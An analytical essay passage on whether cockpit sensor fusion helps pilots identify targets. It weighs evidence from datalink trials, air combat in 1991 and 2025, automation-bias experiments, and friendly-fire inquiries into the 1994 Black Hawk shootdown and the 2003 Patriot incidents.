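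These changes very plausibly lead to more shots, but RAND couldn't measure how much each of them contributed. Its model scored the quality of decisions at 1.0 for the Link 16 group and 0.2 for the voice group. These scores reflect only whether the pilots had enough information to carry out the four tactics well. RAND acknowledges that it had no data on the decisions themselves.

The trials also didn't test the kind of fusion used in the F-35, in which software merges the tracks and controls the sensors. Link 16 put tracks from other aircraft on a screen in the F-15, beside those from the jet's own sensors. The result therefore shows the value of sharing tracks between aircraft, but not how much more a pilot gains from fusion.

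During the Gulf War, coalition aircraft shot down 33 Iraqi fixed-wing aircraft. In 27 of those engagements, an AWACS crew gave the pilots the target's position and identity before they had found it themselves, at an average distance of about 130 kilometres from the fighters. In the engagements that began beyond visual range, the pilots' own radars detected the target at an average of 78 kilometres.

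Yet the pilots in those engagements launched their missiles from an average of only about 19 kilometres away. That was less than a third of the Sparrow's maximum range by Stillion's figures, though its practical range would often have been much shorter, particularly against low or fleeing aircraft. As in the Link 16 trials, the early warning seems mainly to have given pilots time to get into a good position. The launch distances don't support the idea that a pilot who learns of a target sooner will fire from as far away as possible.

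Stillion credits realistic training and better missiles as well as the improved picture. Sparrow missiles that US Air Force crews fired in 1991 succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 11% in Vietnam. Since pilots got more kills from each shot, the number of kills alone can't show that they took more shots.

The most prominent figure for the F-35 is a kill ratio of 20 to 1 in Red Flag 17-1, a US Air Force exercise. Lemons and colleagues cite it in the conclusion of their paper, from a news report of Air Force statements. The aircraft's maker uses the ratio to show the aircraft's quality, but it is weak evidence about fusion. The F-35 is also hard to detect on radar, so its opponents would have struggled even if its pilots had been looking at three separate screens. Both sides' training and the rules for scoring simulated shots also affect the ratio.

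To isolate the effect of fusion, the Air Force would need the same pilots to fly the same aircraft with fusion on and off. The single-sensor control might allow a rough version of this test. For the test to be fair, pilots who had trained only with the fused display would need time to practise without it.

### Better discrimination

A pilot who can detect a target but can't identify it often has to wait, so better identification can let the pilot shoot earlier. US crews over North Vietnam had missiles designed for use beyond visual range but seldom fired them from that far away. On a given day, a few North Vietnamese MiGs might be flying among hundreds of American aircraft. An aircraft that didn't answer IFF was quite likely to be friendly, so crews usually flew close enough to identify it by eye.

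By 1971, some American F-4s had a device called Combat Tree, which could trigger the MiGs' IFF transponders and pick up their replies. Stillion writes that it could identify a MiG at up to 111 kilometres, three times as far as the F-4's radar could detect one. This gave crews a new source of positive evidence that an aircraft was an enemy, which they could not have got by merging their existing sensors.

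Coalition pilots faced the same imbalance of numbers in 1991. On one day early in the war, the coalition flew almost 800 combat sorties over Iraq and the Iraqi air force flew 25. If 5% of coalition IFF systems had failed, about 40 friendly aircraft would not have answered IFF signals, more than all the Iraqi aircraft in the air.

Under the coalition's rules, a pilot did not have to identify an aircraft again before attacking it if an AWACS crew had declared it hostile. Without that declaration, the pilot needed two independent sources of identification. Only the F-15C could meet this requirement alone, because it had both an IFF interrogator and a radar that could recognise an aircraft's type from its engine blades. Unusually, the AWACS crews could see aircraft take off from about three-quarters of Iraq's airbases, so they often knew where a target had come from.

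Sixteen of the 33 kills took place beyond visual range, and Stillion reports that coalition pilots shot down none of their own side's aircraft. This is impressive in such crowded airspace, and it shows that pilots can attack from long range and still identify targets carefully. The sample is small, however. If each of the 33 engagements had carried the same independent risk of hitting a friendly aircraft, a record without mistakes would be consistent with a risk of up to about 9% per engagement. Cockpit fusion also contributed little to this record, since the AWACS crews passed most of their information by voice and people applied the two-source rule.

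The Link 16 trials are even less informative on this point. RAND scored each pilot's knowledge of a track's identity as one if it was correct and zero if it was wrong or unknown. The difference between wrong and unknown matters in a decision to shoot, because a pilot who knows that a contact is unidentified can hold fire, while one who wrongly believes it is hostile may attack a friend. A system could raise pilots' scores by replacing "unknown" labels with guesses, as long as enough of the guesses were right.

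One ambush tactic that RAND describes depends on aircraft being labeled correctly. Some friendly fighters wait with their radars off and may also turn off their IFF transponders. The tactic is possible because the datalink shows other friendly pilots where the waiting fighters are. With its transponder off, a waiting fighter has less protection if its link fails, because the other pilots could see an unidentified aircraft that doesn't answer IFF, close to the enemy they are chasing.

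A clearer display should sometimes lead a pilot not to shoot, for instance by showing a green circle (friendly) just behind a red diamond (hostile). Such cases are hard to find in the public record. Air forces count the aircraft they shoot down, but a pilot's decision to hold fire may be mentioned only in a debriefing. Pilots who speak publicly about fusion mostly describe lower workload and better awareness. Tony Wilson of Lockheed told the National Interest that the mental capacity this frees makes pilots both safer and "more lethal". He may well be right, but neither effect shows that pilots misidentify aircraft less often.

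To measure discrimination, researchers would have to put friendly, hostile and civilian aircraft in the same trial, include tracks with wrong labels, and record every shot and every decision to hold fire. A kill ratio can't replace these measurements, because it can rise even when the rate of mistaken attacks stays the same or increases.

### The air battle of May 2025

The fight between India and Pakistan on the night of 7 May 2025 is the most important recent case of long-range air combat, and one of the most disputed. India had struck targets in Pakistan after an attack in Indian Kashmir killed 26 civilians. *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear* (Shah and Patel, 2025), a Reuters investigation, reports that about 110 aircraft took part in the battle that followed. Both air forces stayed well within their own airspace. Pakistani J-10C fighters fired Chinese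 PL-15 missiles across the border and shot down at least one Indian Rafale.

Pakistani officials said a system called Data Link 17 connected the J-10s with other equipment, including a Swedish-made surveillance aircraft flying farther back. Experts told Reuters that the fighters could use the surveillance aircraft's radar data and keep their own radars off, which would have made them harder to detect. Pakistani officials put the range of the successful shot at about 200 kilometres, and Indian officials said it was longer.

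Assuming the missile averaged one kilometre per second, it would have flown for more than three minutes. The Rafale could have covered 50 kilometres in that time, so a hit would almost certainly have required updates on the aircraft's position during the missile's flight. The account from Pakistan is therefore plausible, and if it is correct, a shared picture made a very long shot possible in this battle.

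But outsiders don't know where the targeting data came from. In *Key Questions about the India-Pakistan Aerial Clashes*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Justin Bronk lists as unknown whether the fighters' own radars or the surveillance aircraft guided the missiles. A Chinese radar designer has since claimed on Chinese state television that the J-10 pilots found and attacked their targets at 200 kilometres with their own radars, according to Soha's Vietnamese report *Tiết lộ cách J-10CE Pakistan bắn hạ Rafale và Su-30MKI*.

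Both accounts come from people with something to promote. The designer was praising a radar he had developed. Pakistan's air chief credited an indigenous network that linked all parts of the force, in a speech reported in *Air Chief Marshal Sidhu reveals details of PAF kill chain* (Rehman, 2026). Both accounts could be partly true if different aircraft used different methods. India has also accused China of giving Pakistan live information on Indian positions. China and Pakistan deny this, according to The Quint's *China’s 1st Public Admission on Backing Pak Reopens Op Sindoor Debate*, although Chinese technicians have said they supported the J-10s on site.

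The number of losses is also uncertain. Pakistan claims that India lost six aircraft, including three Rafales, but the Belfer Center says this figure has not been independently verified. Bronk concludes from wreckage and conversations with officials that India lost one Rafale, one MiG-29, probably a Su-30MKI, and perhaps one more aircraft. Outlook India's *India's Rafales At 32, Pakistan's Erieyes At 7* (2026) reports that an aviation directory now lists 32 active Indian Rafales, down from 35. The directory gives no reason for the change, and Indian defence officials dispute the count, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha, 2026).

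The number of missiles matters more for judging the tactic. Bronk thinks the wreckage found in India fits a battle in which Pakistan fired many missiles at long range, each with a low chance of hitting. In that case, the network gave pilots more opportunities to shoot, but not a reliable way to destroy a target at 200 kilometres. It's also unknown whether the Indian pilots received any warning, which matters because even an old missile can hit a modern fighter at long range if its pilot doesn't know the missile is coming.

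The Indian pilots' mistaken decision seems to have rested on an underestimate of the PL-15 missile's range, which no sensor on the Rafale could measure. Indian officials told Reuters that the pilots believed the missile could reach only about 150 kilometres, so they thought they were out of range. Even if the Rafale's sensor fusion had shown the exact position of every J-10, it would not have corrected that belief. Pakistani officials also say that they disrupted Indian sensors and communications. Indian officials deny that this blinded the Rafales, but acknowledge some effect on the Sukhois.

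The battle provides very little evidence of how well crews can tell enemy aircraft from others. Since both air forces stayed on their own side of the border, a military aircraft over India was almost certainly Indian, and Pakistani crews didn't have to separate enemy aircraft from friendly ones. Airliners were the main risk, and the public accounts don't explain how either side kept track of them. Firing at such distances would be much harder if friendly aircraft were flying among the targets.

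In a Swiss study, the historian Adrien Fontanellaz concludes that Pakistan won a clear tactical victory on the first night but that its air defences later proved inadequate, Balachandran reports. By 10 May, according to The Wire's account of the same study, India had gained air superiority and was striking Pakistani airbases with missiles launched from deep inside Indian airspace.

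## How far people rely on automated identifications

When a fused display labels a track hostile, the pilot has to judge how far to trust the label. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it when it would have helped. A pilot who fires without checking at a friendly aircraft wrongly labelled hostile has misused the label. Ignoring a correct "hostile" label and flying closer for a look is disuse, and the pilot may be shot down.

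Skitka's NASA report *Automation* divides over-reliance into two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it, as when a pilot overlooks an aircraft that has no symbol on the display. In a commission error, people follow a wrong instruction or warning without checking it, or despite other information that contradicts it. Firing at a friendly aircraft because its symbol is red would be a commission error.

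Most experiments on why people rely too much or too little on an automated aid used much simpler tasks than air combat, and many of the participants were students. These experiments are better evidence of why people make such errors than of how often fighter pilots would make them.

### Pilots and a false fire warning

In an experiment reported in *Automation Bias* and described by Aviation Today in March 2000, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. The pilots flew a simulated trip with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the researchers reminded them that an engine fire has five other indicators besides the message on the warning screen. During the flight, the screen showed a false fire warning, and virtually all the pilots shut the engine down.

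In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer. They knew this rule but hadn't applied it in the simulator. Some also remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. If fighter pilots' memories work the same way, a pilot who has attacked the wrong aircraft may sincerely overstate how much evidence there was.

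Every pilot received the false message, so this experiment can't show how often pilots would have made the same mistake without automation. In a simulation by other researchers, also reported by Aviation Today, 75% of crews whose electronic checklists automatically sensed the aircraft's condition shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews with paper checklists.

Mosier and colleagues also made some pilots answerable for their performance. This had no significant effect, but pilots who felt accountable, regardless of group, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same pattern for students and commercial pilots. Feeling accountable may make people check more, but careful people may also be more likely to feel accountable. Fighter pilots' detailed debriefings after missions could help if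 they make pilots feel responsible for checking.

### The same task with and without an aid

Skitka's group ran a more direct comparison with 80 students. The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge went into the red, or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, they had to press the right button. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

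There were 100 events. The aid gave a correct prompt for 88, gave no prompt for six, and gave a false prompt on six occasions. The average numbers of correct responses were:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with a correct prompt from the aid | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the automated aid missed 41% of the events for which it gave no prompt, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a false prompt, students followed it 65% of the time, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six false prompts.

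The aid still raised the total score because it was usually right. By these figures, each correct prompt added about 0.13 correct responses, and each failure removed about 0.52. An aid that failed on more than about one event in five would therefore have lowered the total, if students had trusted it as much. This estimate is rough, partly because the 12 events seem to have been easier to notice than the other 88. Unaided students got nearly all of the 12 right, but only 82% of the others.

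The total also counts all mistakes equally. Shooting down a friendly aircraft is much worse than a moment's delay, so an aid could raise the number of correct decisions and still do more harm than good.

The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they guessed that its directions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. A pilot's statement that they don't fully trust a display is therefore weak evidence that they check it.

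### What helps people check

In a two-seat fighter such as the F-15E, a second person could catch a wrong label. Skitka's next experiment, which is relevant to these aircraft as well as to airliners, compared 48 students working alone with 96 working in pairs. The second member of each pair had to help watch the instruments while also solving multiplication problems. Pairs made as many errors as individuals, and adding the word "Verify" to every prompt made no difference.

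The researchers also varied the training. Students who were taught only that they could check the aid followed an average of 3.84 of the six false prompts. Those who were taught that they must check it followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. A third group was taught about omission and commission errors and how people come to make them, and followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group. None of the training reduced omission errors, perhaps because a missing prompt gives people nothing to verify.

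In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. A fighter pilot approaching an opponent nearly always has competing tasks.

Skitka then tested whether people follow false prompts because they give the gauges too little weight or because they do not look at them at all. She gave 70 students a written description of an emergency in which an airliner's computer indicated that one engine was on fire, while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. The students decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

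When the students could see both sources, they generally followed the more reliable one. Their average choice was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), so they had no overall bias, although some leaned toward one source or the other. Another 69 students, given a story about a car, had almost the same average. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they don't check. The result suggests that people can handle a disagreement sensibly once they see it, but pilots might weigh conflicting sources less well, because the students had no other tasks and no simulated aircraft to fly.

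### Aids that tell friend from foe

In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) studied a task closer to a decision to shoot. They showed 91 students 226 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students had an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. The researchers found a misuse rate of 0.27 and a disuse rate of 0.13, whatever the aid's reliability.

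This doesn't necessarily mean that misuse caused most of the mistakes. With a very good aid, people can make more errors by overruling it than by following its rare mistakes. Suppose the rates are the chances of an error when the aid was wrong and when it was right. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, 100 slides would then produce about three errors when it was wrong and 12 when it was right. With an aid that is right 60% of the time, the figures would be about 11 and eight.

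In the live-fire trials reported in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve military police soldiers fired at friendly and enemy targets with a rifle that carried an identification aid. The aid was right either 100% or 60% of the time, and the soldiers wore goggles that let through different amounts of light. Both the aid's reliability and the goggles affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot at. The effect of one depended on the other, as one would expect if people rely more on an aid when they can't see well. Neither had a significant effect on the number of enemy targets missed, but a trial with 12 people could easily fail to detect such an effect.

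Many identification aids, including IFF, can confirm only that a target is friendly. If they receive no valid reply, they show "unknown", which a hurried soldier may take to mean "enemy". Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested 24 participants with a simulated aid of this kind in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009).

Signal detection theory, the mathematics of choosing between two possibilities on uncertain evidence, provides a standard for how much weight an "unknown" deserves. Let L be the strength of the soldier's own visual evidence, meaning how many times more likely that view would be if the target were an enemy than if it were a friend. Shooting is the better choice when:

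L > (C₁/C₂) × P(friend | unknown) / P(enemy | unknown)

C₁ is again the cost of treating a friend as an enemy, and C₂ is the cost of the opposite mistake. If the two costs are equal and 80% of "unknown" targets are enemies, L has to exceed 0.25. If only 67% are enemies, L has to exceed 0.5, so the soldier should demand visual evidence twice as strong. A soldier who uses the same standard in both cases isn't adjusting to the aid's reliability.

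Wang and colleagues told half of their participants how reliable the "unknown" response was, and these participants adjusted their reliance on it more appropriately than those who had to work out its reliability from experience. Learning from experience would probably be even harder in air combat, where a pilot may fire only a few missiles in a career and may not soon find out whether each label was right.

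### Recommendations and raw information

The form of the help also matters. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 participants match friendly units to enemy targets in a simulation. One kind of automation organised the relevant information, and three others recommended or ranked the choices. The automation was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

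Correct automation made decisions faster. When automation that was right 80% of the time made an error, accuracy fell more with recommendations than with organised information. When the automation was right 60% of the time, both kinds of help led to worse decisions on the trials where the automation failed. The researchers advised designers who can't guarantee perfect recommendations to provide information instead, or to let users inspect the raw data.

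In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001), Sarter and Schroeder found a similar pattern among 27 airline pilots in simulated encounters with ice on the wings or tail. Some displays showed where the ice was, and others told the pilot what to do. Both kinds helped when they were accurate, but pilots did worse with an inaccurate display than with none, especially when it gave commands. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support*, found that air traffic controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with a reliable aid, and did worse when the aid was imperfect.

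A fused identity is hard to place in this comparison. The F-35's fusion engine doesn't recommend an attack, but a red diamond works much like a recommendation when the pilot's orders are to attack enemy aircraft. The diamond also replaces the raw data, which Rovira and colleagues advise letting users inspect.

### False alarms and too little reliance

Some of the clearest evidence from fighter pilots concerns warnings they had learned to distrust. In *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation* (1998), Cafarelli and Hansman tested US Air Force F-16 pilots in a realistic simulator with a missile warning sensor. They set the sensor to one of three false alarm rates and offered two levels of automation.

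As false alarms became more common, pilots trusted the sensor less and reacted more slowly to warnings, and more missiles hit their aircraft. Pilots also came to prefer the lower level of automation, although the higher level improved their chances of survival in these scenarios. Even pilots who had little trust in the sensor kept some automation on. This was reasonable because ignoring a real missile is far more dangerous than reacting to a false alarm.

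*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that student pilots also complied less with warnings of nearby aircraft as false warnings increased. Engineers often make alarms very sensitive because they regard a missed danger as worse than a false alarm, but false alarms can teach pilots to ignore real ones. Similarly, if many symbols on a fused display turn out to be false tracks, such as duplicates, a pilot may start to dismiss new symbols, including real ones.

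Pilots can also reject automation before they have much experience of it. Engineers had been developing the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, since at least 1983. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), published by ASASI, an Australian society of air accident investigators, includes slides from 2017 that say the system met "fierce resistance" from pilots despite its potential to save their lives. It had four confirmed saves by then. ASASI credits the growth of trust partly to interviews with pilots, repeated design changes, and efforts to make the system's behaviour visible. This fits the view in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that reliance depends on the organisation as well as on the user and the technical design.

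### When people prefer a human source

Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, found no general preference for automation among French military aircrew. They tested 37 student pilots and 37 operational fighter pilots and navigators. In each trial, a human controller on the ground and an autonomous AI drone sent different pictures of the supposed target of a ground attack, and participants had five seconds to choose one. Each source had a stated reliability of 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and every participant made 64 choices.

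| | Students who chose the human's picture | Operational crew who chose the human's picture |
|---|---|---|
| Human labelled more reliable | 76% | 89% |
| Both labelled equally reliable | 60% | 71% |
| AI labelled more reliable | 37% | 28% |

When the human and the AI were rated equally reliable, the operational crew clearly preferred the human. The students' preference for the human was weaker and could have arisen by chance (p = 0.07), as could the difference between the groups (p = 0.08). When the AI was rated more reliable, both groups mostly followed it, though students still chose the human more than a third of the time.

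Marchand and colleagues interpret the results as showing no automation bias, and suggest that the bias may be fading as people become more familiar with technology. The second claim goes further than the experiment can support. The researchers balanced the pictures so that people were equally likely to choose either one, and participants couldn't look for further evidence. The experiment therefore measured which source people preferred, whereas Skitka's false prompts measured whether people checked the gauges. Someone who prefers human advice could still fail to check them.

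The French results agree quite well with Skitka's results for emergencies presented on paper, in which people also saw two conflicting sources with stated reliabilities and mostly chose the better one. Operational crew also had practical reasons to favour the human controller. They had flown real missions of this kind and knew what a ground controller could do, but none had worked with the imaginary drone.

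In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to over-rely on it, and over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Pilots may not follow this pattern, but it is a reason to doubt that a short briefing on a new identification system will prevent over-reliance.

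Experienced pilots can also tell good automation from bad when they can observe each system separately. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics of trust* (Dolan, 2024) reports an experiment by Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues. Thirteen fighter pilots each flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator while supervising four drones. They watched for errors and chose one drone to strike a ground target. In four of the scenarios, one drone was unreliable.

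The faulty drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the other drones, although earlier laboratory work had suggested it would. It did increase the pilots' workload. Lyons stresses that the sample was small and that other researchers need to repeat the experiment. With 13 pilots, a modest loss of trust could have gone undetected.

### Does showing confidence help?

People use reliability information fairly well when they have it, so an obvious remedy is to display it. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tried this in *Beyond Identity* (2011), using a simulated infantry aid. They showed reliability either as a pie chart or as a mesh of randomly arranged coloured cells, whose mix of colours represented how reliable the identification was. They placed the pie chart or mesh either within the identity symbol or apart from it.

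Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the reliability information was part of the identity symbol. They also distinguished targets better with the mesh than with the pie chart. In a second experiment with brief views of still scenes, the improvement in distinguishing targets appeared only at the lower reliability levels. This suggests building the uncertainty into the symbol in cockpit displays, since a pilot under pressure may not look at a separate number.

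A study of qualified pilots gives stronger support. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter tested 30 flight instructors in a moving simulator. Each flew 28 approaches with an aid that used a neural network to detect ice. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the others saw its confidence in each judgement as conditions changed.

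The pilots who saw the aid's confidence change had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. Knowing the aid's average reliability can't provide this benefit, because an aid that is right 90% of the time overall may be right 99% of the time in easy cases and 60% in hard ones, and the average doesn't tell a pilot which kind of case he or she is facing.

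These results probably overstate how much a confidence display would help a pilot decide whether to shoot. A pilot in icing conditions can feel how the aircraft responds and change course, but a fighter pilot who has launched a missile may get no useful feedback until it hits. The displayed confidence can also be wrong, and may be high for the labels the pilot most needs to question.

### Why fusion makes checking harder

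The students who followed Skitka's false prompts had an unusually good chance to catch them, because the gauges on the same screen were always right and unaffected by the aid. An F-35 pilot who doubts a red diamond has no such independent check, because the label already combines the cues the pilot might compare.

Looking at a single sensor's tracks may not help a pilot check an identification. If the fusion engine labelled a contact hostile mainly because the contact's radar signal matched an enemy type, seeing the same match in the emitter data adds no evidence, though the pilot may feel more certain. A useful check would need evidence the engine did not use, such as a visual sighting or a report from a controller who tracked the aircraft from take-off.

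The formula for the soldier who receives an "unknown" reply also applies to a pilot. The soldier can look at the target, but a pilot beyond visual range who has no independent evidence has an L of one, which favours neither side. The decision then depends entirely on the label, so the pilot needs to know how reliable it is.

Skitka's students weighed conflicting sources sensibly when they saw both, and the fighter pilots in Lyons's experiment could watch each drone's behaviour separately. A pilot whose display hides conflicts between sources can do neither. Designers could help by marking only the tracks on which important sources conflict, which would add less clutter than showing all the evidence. Project Overwatch showed the pilot two systems' identifications, but no published result shows whether a conflict between them led the pilot to check.

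None of this means that pilots with separate instruments made fewer mistakes. The chance of acting on a wrong identification depends on how often the identification is wrong and how often the pilot fails to catch it:

P(acting on a wrong label) = P(label is wrong) × P(pilot follows it, if it is wrong)

Suppose a crew with separate instruments gets the first identification wrong 5% of the time and catches half of those mistakes. It then acts on a wrong identification 2.5% of the time. If a fused label is wrong only 1% of the time but the pilot catches just one mistake in ten, the pilot acts on a wrong identification 0.9% of the time. In this example, fusion is much safer overall, even though the pilot catches a smaller share of the mistakes.

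That advantage depends on the label staying accurate. If several squadrons load the wrong IFF codes and the fused label is then wrong 5% of the time, a pilot who still catches only one mistake in ten will act on a wrong label 4.5% of the time. The wrong codes would also affect a crew with separate instruments, but that crew would be more likely to notice that its sources disagreed.

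## Friendly fire and the tactical picture

In the last example, a crew with separate instruments had a better chance of noticing a wrong identification, but real crews have missed such mistakes with every kind of display. The best evidence of how this happens comes from official inquiries into friendly fire, meaning mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces. Investigators can interview the people involved and reconstruct what each saw and believed. But they start from a known mistake and work backwards, which tends to make the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time.

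A mistaken attack usually has several causes, and each needs a different remedy. In a sensing fault, a sensor or IFF system fails to deliver the evidence it should. In a fusion fault, the evidence exists somewhere, but neither software nor people attach it to the right track in the shooter's picture. A display fault hides evidence the system has or makes it look more reliable than it is. Training faults concern what crews have learned to do, and command faults concern orders, procedures and planning.

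### Two Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, draws on more than 160 interviews about the shootdown and the Air Force's investigation of it.

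The F-15s' radars detected two contacts. The pilots said they tried to identify the contacts electronically and failed. They reported this twice to the crew of an AWACS flying over Turkey, whose job included identifying unknown aircraft. The AWACS crew knew Black Hawks were in the area but didn't tell the pilots. Some controllers on board even knew these helicopters were American, according to a July 1994 New York Times report reproduced in US Deadly Events' *1994 — April 14, Two USAF F-15s Shoot down 2 USA Black Hawks*.

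The pilots also had reason to expect no friendly aircraft. Their task was to enter the zone first and search it before the day's other flights arrived, so any aircraft already there probably looked suspicious.

The rules required the pilots to identify the contacts by eye, and each pilot flew past once. GAO found that the pilots were unlikely to have seen the helicopters' markings at the speeds, heights and distances they flew. Assuming a fighter flew at 230 metres per second and approached a helicopter from behind that was flying at 60, it would close the last 500 metres in about three seconds. The lead pilot identified the helicopters as Hinds, a Soviet-designed type that Iraq used. His wingman couldn't positively identify them but didn't say so, and the lead pilot may have taken his silence for agreement.

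The pilots then shot down both helicopters. Under the operation's airspace rules, they should first have reported the unknown aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, an officer aboard the AWACS. About a week earlier, the director of operations for the coalition's air component had reminded fighter pilots of this rule, because some F-15 pilots had at first ignored an Airborne Command Element's instruction to break off an intercept of an Iraqi aircraft.

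The Air Force's investigation board, which had 42 days for its inquiry, blamed a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the task force's headquarters and a failure to integrate Army helicopter flights with Air Force operations. It continued with mistakes by the AWACS crew and ended with the lead pilot's misidentification and the wingman's silence.

GAO accepted that the board had investigated extensively but found errors and omissions in its report. The board's president had blamed the missing electronic reply on the helicopters' use of the wrong IFF code, a conclusion GAO called erroneous. The board had also quoted a commander who claimed that the Airborne Command Element had no authority to stop the attack, although the board had evidence that it did. Officials from the operation told GAO that F-15 pilots' discipline was poor at the time and that the two pilots involved had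 no reason to hurry.

Of the 14 officers the military investigated, one went before a court-martial and was acquitted. Another received a formal reprimand as punishment, nine received administrative letters, and three faced no action. The Defense Department didn't let GAO interview the officials who made these decisions.

A working IFF reply would probably have prevented the attack, but so would a one-sentence radio message giving the pilots information the AWACS crew already had. The two pilots had separate instruments, a radio and a view of the targets, but they missed several chances to catch the mistake. The military later made hundreds of corrections, including adding Black Hawk flight times to the daily schedule it sent to aircrews.

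### Patriot batteries and coalition aircraft, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three aircrew. Software had misidentified both aircraft, whereas a person made the wrong identification in 1994. Patriot is a ground-based system whose radar tracks objects and whose computers identify them. Operators see the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. In a third incident during the invasion, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery.

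The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to base in Kuwait late on 22 March. The battery tracked it by radar, but the battery's IFF did not identify it as friendly. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded more broadly that Mode IV, the coded military form of IFF then in use, had performed "very poorly". It had also performed poorly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

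Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. These labels gave only the type of object, but a crew that sees a missile heading toward its position has little reason to ask whose it is. Mistaking an aircraft for a missile therefore also meant treating it as hostile. The mistake left the crew less time to check, because a missile travelling at 700 metres per second covers 20 kilometres in less than half a minute.

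The crew that shot down the Tornado believed it was defending itself, and CENTCOM's investigators found that it had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. If so, the rules themselves allowed the crew to kill two allies, which makes the case more worrying. The British inquiry put more weight on the battery. According to The Register (2004), the inquiry blamed a "system error" linked to the IFF failure and described the crew as inexperienced, heavily reliant on technology, and short of equipment that could have helped it recognise the aircraft. The two accounts are compatible, since a faulty transponder is dangerous mainly when nothing else at the battery can make up for it.

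Training added to the problem. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a US Army briefing that acknowledged Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had atrophied.

The Defense Science Board also found that the picture the batteries shared with the rest of the force was poor. The links and software for exchanging data and matching tracks between Patriot, AWACS and the Navy's air defence ships were inadequate, although people tended to assume that these systems did both routinely. A battery could be "very much alone", and some had weak connections even to their own battalion headquarters.

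The batteries mostly ran automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach makes sense during a heavy missile attack, when people can't react fast enough. But the 30-day campaign involved only nine engagements of ballistic missiles, compared with about 41,000 coalition flights. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, the board estimated that batteries had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. If there were three million, a system that made a dangerous mistake once in a million opportunities would still make about three.

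How safe the system looks depends on the measure used. The batteries shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights, but of the 11 targets they engaged, nine were missiles and two, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. A pilot deciding whether to fly past a battery would care about the first figure, but an operator deciding whether to let the system fire on a target shown as a threat needs something closer to the second.

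The F-16 incident reversed the roles. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked the fighter, which attacked a radar in response. The Defense Science Board adds that the attackers believed the battery was an enemy missile system. Being tracked gave the pilot a reason to make that mistake. The board's full report is classified, and its public summary doesn't describe what the F-16's warning equipment showed. Still, of the cases in the group, this one most resembles a modern pilot's problem with an ambiguous emitter.

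The board recommended fixing Mode IV, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control over the system. The first two directly address known causes. More operator control is less certain to help, because the F-15 pilots of 1994 had complete control of their weapons. An operator who sees only the computer's icon would have more responsibility for the decision without any better evidence for making it.

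### USS Gettysburg, 2024

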